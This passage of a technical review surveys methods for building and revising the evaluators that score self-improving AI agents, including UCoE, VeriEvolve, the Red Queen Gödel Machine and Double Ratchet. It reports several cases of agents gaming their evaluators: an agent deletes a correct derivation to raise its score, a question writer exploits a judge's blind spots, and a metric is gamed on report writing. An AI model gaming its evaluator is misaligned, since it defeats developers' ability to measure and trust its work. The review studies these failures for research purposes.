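
- has a higher accuracy on its weakest family
- wins more than it loses on a separate set of pairs where only one of the two versions succeeds
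- loses no more than five percentage points of accuracy in any family of that set.

In the detailed Arena-Hard run, the first proposed version met these conditions. It gave more weight to correctness, and its accuracy on the weakest family rose from 42% to 50%. At 50%, its driving capacity was zero, and the guarantee was no better than chance. UCoE rejected the second proposed version, which scored only 17% on its weakest family.

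The updated evaluator also made at least one mistake worse. The agent had correctly derived a formula that depended on n, but the evaluator objected to this dependence. The agent responded by deleting the derivation and leaving only the formula, which raised its score from 0.17 to 0.95. Under the old evaluator, the same edit would have raised the score by only 0.25. The outside judge preferred the original draft. The contrast tests could not have revealed this fault, because they damage good answers and don't check whether the evaluator rejects correct reasoning.

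The best evidence that updates help comes from a run with Qwen3-14B. After 256 tasks, Xu and colleagues split the run into two copies that were identical except that one adopted a new evaluator. On the remaining 244 mathematics tasks, the outside judge preferred the copy with the new evaluator 37 times and the other copy 17 times, with 190 ties. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance, though it comes from a single update.

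The evaluators were less reliable on natural repairs than these results suggest. On a writing benchmark, a separate scoring model checked the repairs that Qwen3-8B had proposed. It judged that 231 repairs improved the draft and 156 made it worse. UCoE had accepted 99 of the improvements (a true-pass rate of 43%) and 33 of the harmful repairs (a false-pass rate of 21%), for a J of about 0.22. The scoring model's errors may make this estimate of J too low, but UCoE still discarded many useful repairs.

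### Checking a generated evaluator against a trusted one

Some open-ended instructions have results that a program can inspect. If an agent reorganises a folder, for example, a program can check the files' names, contents and locations. *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) had a language model read such instructions and describe correct results, wrong results and near misses. A model in a separate role then wrote an evaluator, a program that had to tell these results apart. The researchers compared the finished evaluator's verdicts with those of an expert-written program for MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks that require software tools. They used the evaluator only if the two programs agreed on at least 85% of the results.

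On 30 file-management tasks, the generated evaluators agreed with the trusted programs on all 141 invented results, so all 30 qualified. On 122 results that agents produced later, they agreed on 113, and the other nine were three false passes and six false fails. The invented results were evidently easier to judge than the agents' real mistakes. Database tasks were harder. The models produced evaluators for 18 of 21, and 15 of these met the 85% threshold.

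The agents then searched for better ways of working, using only the generated evaluators' scores. A weaker agent based on GLM-5.2 went from 6 successful file tasks to 18, and one based on Claude went from 27 to all 30, as measured by the trusted programs. So an evaluator with a few faults can still guide a useful search.

Li and colleagues removed the three false passes by comparing the weaker agent's accepted result with the stronger agent's correct one. If the instruction required the difference, a model turned it into a new pair of test cases and revised the evaluator. The revision also had to preserve all earlier verdicts. After one such revision, the weaker agent completed one of the three tasks correctly.

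The researchers hid the trusted programs from the models but relied on those programs to decide which evaluators to admit, find false passes and confirm correct results. Writing each MCPMark task and its program takes an expert several hours. The experiment shows that generated evaluators can work, but it does not yet show that a developer can safely use them where no trusted program exists.

### Whether agents can design whole evaluations

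*EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can design a cheaper replacement for expensive benchmarks. Each agent had three hours, $100 for its own work and $100 for trial runs. It had to submit at least 100 questions with graders, covering coding, office work and reasoning. The researchers then used each evaluation to score 13 models and compared the results with those from 14 established benchmarks. While designing their evaluations, the agents had access to only four of the models and the scores from only six of the benchmarks.

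The best evaluations put about 75% of pairs of models in the same order as the benchmarks, where chance would give 50%. The highest achievable score was 91%, because the benchmarks order some pairs differently from one another. A human-designed random sample of 120 public questions reached 68%. When compared on the same models, only four of the eight complete agent-designed evaluations ordered more pairs correctly than this sample.

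Claude Fable 5.1's evaluation reproduced the visible benchmarks' scores best, but Grok 4.7's did better on the hidden benchmarks. To match the models it could see, Grok had put nearly all the weight for office work on six of its 20 questions. Weighting the questions equally reproduced the benchmarks' scores better but hardly changed the ordering.

Grok's evaluation ordered the most pairs correctly and was also the cheapest to run, so a useful evaluation doesn't have to be expensive. But each agent made only one evaluation, and ranking 13 different models is easier than detecting a small improvement between two versions of one agent.

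### How much trusted labelling each approach needs

| Approach | Trusted information |
|---|---|
| UCoE, by Xu and colleagues | No human verdicts, only the assumption that each edit makes the response worse |
| SelfSuite with labels, by Asgari and colleagues | Ten expert verdicts per environment, six to propose changes and four to accept them |
| VeriEvolve, by Li and colleagues | One expert-written program per task |
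| EvalResearchBench, by Zhang and colleagues | Scores of four models on up to six benchmarks, plus existing tasks and grading materials |
| Agreement on SummEval, by Narayanan | Ratings by eight people for each of 1,600 summaries |

These amounts are not directly comparable. One benchmark score can summarise hundreds of checked answers, and one of VeriEvolve's trusted programs can check any number of results for its task.

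Contrast tests are an easy way to discard poor evaluators, since a program can produce as many pairs as the developer needs. Trusted labels are more useful on the agent's real attempts, where VeriEvolve's evaluators made errors that their invented tests had missed.

A handful of labeled attempts can expose a bad evaluator but is too few to show that an evaluator is good. If an evaluator correctly rejects four bad attempts out of four, it could still pass up to 53% of bad attempts, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, it would have to reject 59 out of 59. That result would apply only to the kinds of attempts in the test, and an improving agent will soon make different ones.

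## Revising the evaluator as the agent improves

An evaluator can pass every test before training and still become useless later, because the agent's work changes and the evaluator does not.

### Why a fixed evaluator goes stale

The most visible reason to revise an evaluator is saturation, which affects judges as well as benchmarks. Iacob and colleagues searched for better paper-writing agents, using one fixed AI reviewer to score every paper. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the best writer's validation papers, so no later writer could score higher. The papers were probably not that good, since the reviewer agreed with only about 78% of the known decisions on human-written papers.

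The agent's errors also change. Early reports on wood stoves might leave out the cost to households, and a judge that notices missing content will guide the agent well. Once the agent corrects this, its remaining errors may be citations of real studies that don't support the claims they are cited for. The judge's accuracy on the early reports is weak evidence that it can detect these errors.

Errors also become harder to detect as models get stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Variation in Verification*, using 14 open models and GPT-4o on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each model solved problems and checked solutions from all 15 models without seeing the correct answers. For each problem and solver, the sample contained four correct and four wrong solutions where possible.

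As the solvers became stronger, the checkers rejected a substantially smaller share of wrong solutions and accepted only a slightly larger share of correct ones. The difficulty of a problem had no consistent effect on how often checkers caught wrong solutions, so the drop seems to come from the solvers' strength itself rather than from stronger solvers failing on harder problems, where mistakes might be less obvious.

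An evaluator's J is its true-pass rate minus its false-pass rate. An evaluator that passes 90% of good attempts and 20% of bad ones has a J of 0.7. If the agent's errors become subtle enough that half of the bad attempts pass, J falls to 0.4, even though the evaluator hasn't changed.

A stronger checker does not always solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was sometimes hardly more useful than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters when solvers were strong or questions were very easy or very hard, because neither checker helped much. Their study compares different models rather than one model as it improves, and covers only questions with definite answers. It supports the expectation that an evaluator will lose accuracy as its agent improves, but doesn't show how fast.

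### The case against a moving standard

Revising the evaluator makes progress harder to measure. If an agent's reports score 80 in March and 70 in June under a stricter judge, the two scores don't show whether the reports got better or worse. A developer can solve this by keeping the March reports and having the new judge score them too.

A more serious danger is that the evaluator and the agent drift together. Suppose a judge scores confident prose slightly too high. The agent learns to write confidently, and the developer then chooses the next judge by how well it agrees with the previous one on the agent's recent reports. This bias can grow with each round while the scores keep rising, and nothing inside the loop reveals it.

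In a July 2026 post about their project, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues accept both objections. Their searches with a fixed evaluator stalled because all the good candidates looked alike, but they warn that "improvement" loses its meaning if the target keeps shifting. They compare their solution to a teacher who holds the level steady until the student masters it, then raises it.

### One cycle of the Red Queen Gödel Machine

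Their system takes its name from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, by which species must keep evolving because their competitors do. It searches as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, favouring agents whose descendants do well. Each entry in its archive is a workspace that contains task agents, evaluators and a meta-agent that edits all of them. One cycle works as follows:

1. **Freeze the evaluator.** The system fixes one evaluator for each task that needs one. This evaluator scores every agent until the next checkpoint, and the interval between checkpoints is called an epoch.
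2. **Search.** The meta-agents edit copies of their workspaces. This produces new writers and new reviewers, but the new reviewers have no influence yet on the writers' scores.
3. **Test the challengers.** At the checkpoint, the system compares the current evaluator with the new ones on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. For paper reviewers, the anchor consists of papers that people wrote and the known decisions to accept or reject them. The comparison uses the cautious 5th-percentile estimate.
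4. **Replace the evaluator only if a challenger wins.** A tie keeps the current one.
5. **Erase the old evaluator's scores.** Each score carries a record of the evaluators that influenced it. The system deletes the scores that depended on the replaced evaluator and recalculates the ranking. Results from program tests stay, and so do the papers and programs themselves.

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 18 of writer A's 20 papers, and its stricter successor accepted 12 of writer B's 20. If the old reviewer's scores were kept, A would rank above B even though different reviewers judged their papers. Once those scores are erased, the new reviewer scores A's saved papers the next time the search returns to A, so A doesn't have to write them again.

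In a control run without erasure, replacing the reviewer barely changed the ranking of agents (correlation of at least 0.90 with the old ranking), and replacements eventually stopped. It is less clear that erasure produces better evaluators, because the final reviewer matched 95.0% of the anchor decisions with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of error of more than ten points.

The re-scoring that erasure requires stays manageable because checkpoints become rarer, coming after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. The total number of re-scorings is therefore at most twice the number of evaluations. For the usual budget of 12,288 evaluations, that is at most 24,576 re-scorings. Replacing the evaluator after every evaluation could require about 75 million.

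### What the bound guarantees

Let Q(e) be evaluator e's exact score on the anchor, and suppose every candidate's estimated score is within η of its exact score. If the system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The new evaluator's exact score is at least its estimate minus η. Its estimate is at least as high as the old evaluator's estimate, which is at least Q(old) − η. The new evaluator's exact score is therefore at least Q(old) − 2η.

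With η = 0.05, an evaluator that is right on 80% of the anchor might be estimated at 75%, and a challenger that is right on 71% might be estimated at 76%. The challenger would replace the evaluator despite being nine points worse. The bound therefore limits the loss from a replacement but does not guarantee a gain. If the system instead compares exact scores on the whole anchor, every replacement raises Q.

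Neither version guarantees that the evaluator judges the agent's own work better, because Q is measured only on the anchor examples, and the agent may make mistakes that none of them contain. If some anchor labels are wrong, a higher Q can also mean that the evaluator has learned to reproduce those errors. The bound guarantees only that the new evaluator won't be much worse than the old one on the same examples, not that agents will improve under it.

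### Results in coding, papers and proofs

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with hyperagents that use the Huxley-Gödel search and keep their evaluators fixed. The table shows the best agent from each search, except for robot rewards, where it averages five searches of each kind:

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software tasks) | Held-out tasks passed | 21 of 28 (75.0%) | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
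| Polyglot (programming exercises) | Held-out tasks passed | 116 of 166 (69.9%) | 119 of 166 (71.7%) |
| Robot rewards | Jump height in metres | 0.306 ± 0.128 | 0.365 ± 0.053 |
| Paper writing | Acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% ± 4.0 | 40.5% ± 4.8 |
| Proof writing | Mean grade out of 7 | 3.73 ± 0.43 | 4.33 ± 0.41 |

The margins are standard deviations for robot rewards, 95% intervals for papers and standard errors for proofs.

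On DeepSWE, the agents' scores differ by only two tasks. Even if the winner solved every task the baseline solved and two more, it would get both extra tasks by chance one time in four. It also led by two tasks at medium reasoning effort and by one at high effort. The unmodified model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 68.8% at low effort, so both searches may have improved on it, but the experiment doesn't show that revising the evaluator helped.

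The reviewer's record on DeepSWE is another reason for doubt. It judged each patch from the code to add a second opinion to the program tests. The system replaced the reviewer 11 times, and the winning coder appeared after the third replacement. The reviewer's anchor score had risen with each replacement, from 0.03 to 0.22. But every reviewer before the last accepted nearly all patches, good or bad, and their J on the coders' patches ranged from −0.04 to 0.08. Iacob and colleagues note that such verdicts give the search almost no signal.

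The last reviewer accepted 35.0% of passing patches and 20.8% of failing ones, for a J of 0.14. It was better at rejecting failing patches, partly because it rejected most patches, including passing ones. If co-evolution helped the winning coder, the benefit may have come from shared code, since 83% of the accepted code changes either affected code that both roles used or changed both roles.

On Polyglot, the lead is three tasks. The search used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens than the baseline, which may matter more to a developer than the small difference in score.

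For robot rewards, the system changed the tasks instead of the evaluator, adding obstacles to the robot's walking course as the search went on. All five searches with added obstacles produced a robot that could jump, compared with three of five with unchanged tasks. This comparison is more informative than the coding ones because the searches were repeated, but the difference could still be due to chance.

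The improvement in paper writing is much larger. It also doesn't depend on a longer search, because a writer found at about the same cost as the baseline had an acceptance rate of 38.8%. One of the four reviewers came from the system's own search, but most of the gain remains without it, with acceptance rates of 25.7% for the baseline and 43.7% for the best writer. The published intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat the four reviews of each paper as independent. More importantly, no person read the papers, so the result shows that the writer better satisfied a varied panel of AI reviewers, but not whether it wrote better research papers.

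The evidence from proofs is weaker. The agents wrote proofs for 20 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and three AI graders marked them. The best agent required about four times as much search as the baseline. An earlier agent from the same run scored 3.73, the same as the baseline. A hand-designed proof-writing system scored 4.07 and earned full marks on 55.0% of gradings, against 48.3%. Excluding the grader from the system's own search, the evolved agent scored 4.03 and the hand-designed one 4.08.

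In a separate experiment with a different model, Iacob and colleagues switched off parts of the method. Provers scored 3.60 with the full method (95% interval 2.55 to 4.67) and 3.05 with a fixed evaluator (2.11 to 4.04). Graders matched human marks exactly in 67.3% of cases with the full method and 65.7% with a fixed evaluator. Both differences favor the full method, as expected, but they are too small to confirm that replacing evaluators caused an improvement.

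### A reviewer that favoured AI-written papers

The paper-writing experiments also revealed a bias that the anchor could not detect. A reviewer from the baseline search accepted 45% of human-written papers but 64% to 86% of AI-written ones, depending on the writer. The anchor contained only human-written papers, so a reviewer could score well on it and still be lenient towards AI-written ones.

To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The new objective was

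Q_P = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r_P/4

where p₊ is accuracy on anchor papers that deserve acceptance, p₋ is accuracy on those that deserve rejection, and r_P is the share of the collected AI papers that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, the same as one that accepts everything, so neither can win by ignoring the papers.

The search then selected a reviewer whose instructions tell it to require a clear contribution and sound evidence, and not to be "swayed by fluent writing alone". This reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the co-evolved writers. Its accuracy on held-out human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewers found before the change, but the test included only 100 papers, so the difference could be noise.

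Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally strict with AI and human work. Equal acceptance rates would show this only if the AI and human papers were equally good, which nobody measured. If the AI papers were much worse, the reviewer would still be too lenient toward them. The correction also assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection. Some may have been good, since the only evidence against them was that an AI wrote them and a lenient reviewer accepted them.

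The correction also changes the guarantee. Each new collection of papers gives a new objective, so the bound needs another term for how much the objective has moved:

Q_next(new) ≥ Q_current(old) − 2η − δ

Here δ is the largest change in any evaluator's score caused by moving to the new objective. If the collection changes a lot, δ is large and the bound guarantees little.

### Metrics built from ten examples

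Few developers have a hundred trusted verdicts for every kind of work. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Double Ratchet, a system that starts with ten trusted verdicts. It evolves the evaluation metric along with the agent's skills, and it uses the metric's scores to create, revise and discard those skills.

The metric combines small detectors, each designed to detect one drawback. For the wood-stove report, one detector might flag unsourced cost estimates, and another might flag recommendations that ignore an objection raised earlier. The system searches for a combination that agrees with the ten anchor examples. It also favours agreement among the detectors on unlabelled outputs. A separate anchor, which the search never uses, serves as an audit.

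The audit is necessary because ten examples are easy to fit by luck. If each label is pass or fail, a metric that assigns labels at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. A search through 1,000 such metrics has a 62% chance of finding at least one that matches all ten.

Zhang and colleagues tested Double Ratchet on programming, database queries and report writing. On held-out tasks, it retained 88% to 110% of the gain that the same skill-building loop achieved using ground truth or, where there was none, the best available rubric. A figure above 100% could reflect noise or an imperfect reference rubric, so it does not mean that the metric was better than the truth.

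This is stronger evidence for a learned metric than a high agreement rate would be. It also shows that a small anchor can be enough when people can break quality down into separate, recognisable faults.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards that tied the metric to the anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector that no longer distinguished good work from bad. Removing the rules for creating and discarding detectors did not have this effect. Consensus alone cannot prevent the collapse, because detectors that never find a fault agree with one another perfectly.

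Even with an anchor, the agent learned to game the report metric. An independent judge detected the problem because it did not miss the same flaws as the metric, and adding one detector fixed it. After the fix, a judge told what the task was preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of pairs, excluding ties.

### What other systems hold fixed

Other systems revise their evaluators without a labelled anchor, or with one that arrives late. They differ mainly in what they keep out of the loop's reach:

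| System | What changes | What stays fixed | Outside verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Code and prompts of agents, evaluators and meta-agents | The anchor, the scoring code and, within each epoch, the evaluator | About 100 labelled examples per evaluator |
| Double Ratchet | Detectors and skills | The anchors | Ten examples, plus a separate audit set |
| Agentic Self-Learning | The weights shared by all roles, and the questions | The search tools and training procedure | None at first, then a small amount late in training |
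| Verify by Doing | Instructions, skills and checks of the agent and evaluator | Weights, task requirements and acceptance rules | None |

In Sun and colleagues' Agentic Self-Learning method, one model writes questions, answers them with a search tool and judges the answers. Training improves each of these three roles in turn.

The question writer is rewarded for questions on which the judge's scores vary. The reward is highest when four of eight answers pass, and zero when all pass or all fail. This encourages questions at the edge of the agent's ability, but a question that confuses the judge also produces mixed scores. When Sun and colleagues stopped training the judge, the question writer learned to exploit the judge's blind spots, and the agent stopped improving. Continuing to train the judge reduced the problem.

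A small amount of real verification data late in training raised the level the agent could reach, so the judge's ability, rather than a lack of questions, seems to have limited the agent. Before that data is added, the model supplies both the questions and the reference answers, so the judge may learn to accept mistakes that all three roles share.

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the evaluator while the agent works on a single task, and resets everything before the next one. The evaluator uses tools to inspect what the agent did, for example by reading the cells of a budget spreadsheet instead of only its headings. In one marketing task, the evaluator found a contact sheet that the agent had reported as unavailable. The system turned this finding into an instruction for the agent and a new check for the evaluator.

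To decide whether to keep a revised evaluator, the system has the old and new versions inspect the same results. A fixed reviewer then compares the evidence in their reports twice, switching the order the second time. The new evaluator replaces the old one only if the reviewer prefers its evidence both times. The system tests a revised agent separately and keeps it only if the evaluator prefers the agent's own new result, because choosing an older result is not evidence in favour of the revised agent.

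On AutomationBench, which has 600 office tasks, the method completed 37.0%, compared with 33.7% for an adapted Red Queen Gödel Machine and 42.6% for a search with access to the benchmark's true scores. The adapted version also had to work without its labelled anchor, so the comparison does not show that the anchor is unnecessary.

The clearest evidence that the evaluator improved comes from a test in which Lin and colleagues had the first and final evaluators choose among the same six results for each task. The final evaluator's choices passed 4.6 percentage points more often. Since the results were the same, better agents cannot explain the difference.

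The effect on the whole system was smaller. Freezing the evaluator lowered the score by 1.6 points on AutomationBench, 2.4 on banking tasks and 1.3 on professional documents. Each loss is about as large as its standard error, but all three scores fell. The runs lasted three rounds, too few to show whether the evaluator and agent would drift together. The fixed reviewer is also an instance of the same model as the evaluator and agent, so it can share their mistakes. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook a file's timestamp for a business date and chose a wrong result.

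*DUET* (2026) likewise keeps the underlying models fixed. It alternates between updating the agent's prompts and skills and updating the grader's, and it limits the size of each update. Alternating doesn't show whether the grader has improved, however. Running the evaluator in a separate session, where it cannot see the agent's reasoning, gives it some independence, but it is still subject to errors in the model's weights.

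### When the anchor goes out of date

A fixed anchor limits drift, but its labels can become wrong. Suppose the city adopts a new air-quality law. A good report on wood stoves must now mention it, but the anchor still labels reports that follow the old law as correct. An evaluator that applies the new law would then score lower against the anchor than one that doesn't. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which examines agents that change themselves while working on credit decisions, reports an extreme case in which stale labels caused the check on new versions to reject every correct change.

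An anchor can also be accurate but too narrow. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a good anchor keeps evaluators accurate but confines them to the distinctions already in its labels. In their post, they propose using the anchor as a guardrail and adding other objectives, as they did with the AI-written papers. This gives the evaluator room to improve, but the added objectives need their own outside checks, since an evaluator can get better at a badly chosen objective without losing accuracy on the anchor.

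Adding trusted verdicts on the agent's recent work addresses both problems. The new examples should include attempts that the current evaluator accepts, because rejected attempts can't reveal a false pass. The developer can keep the old examples whose labels still hold, to check whether the evaluator has become worse at judging them. Both the current evaluator and its challengers then need new scores on the revised anchor, because scores based on different standards shouldn't be ranked together. The Red Queen Gödel Machine erases old scores for the same reason.
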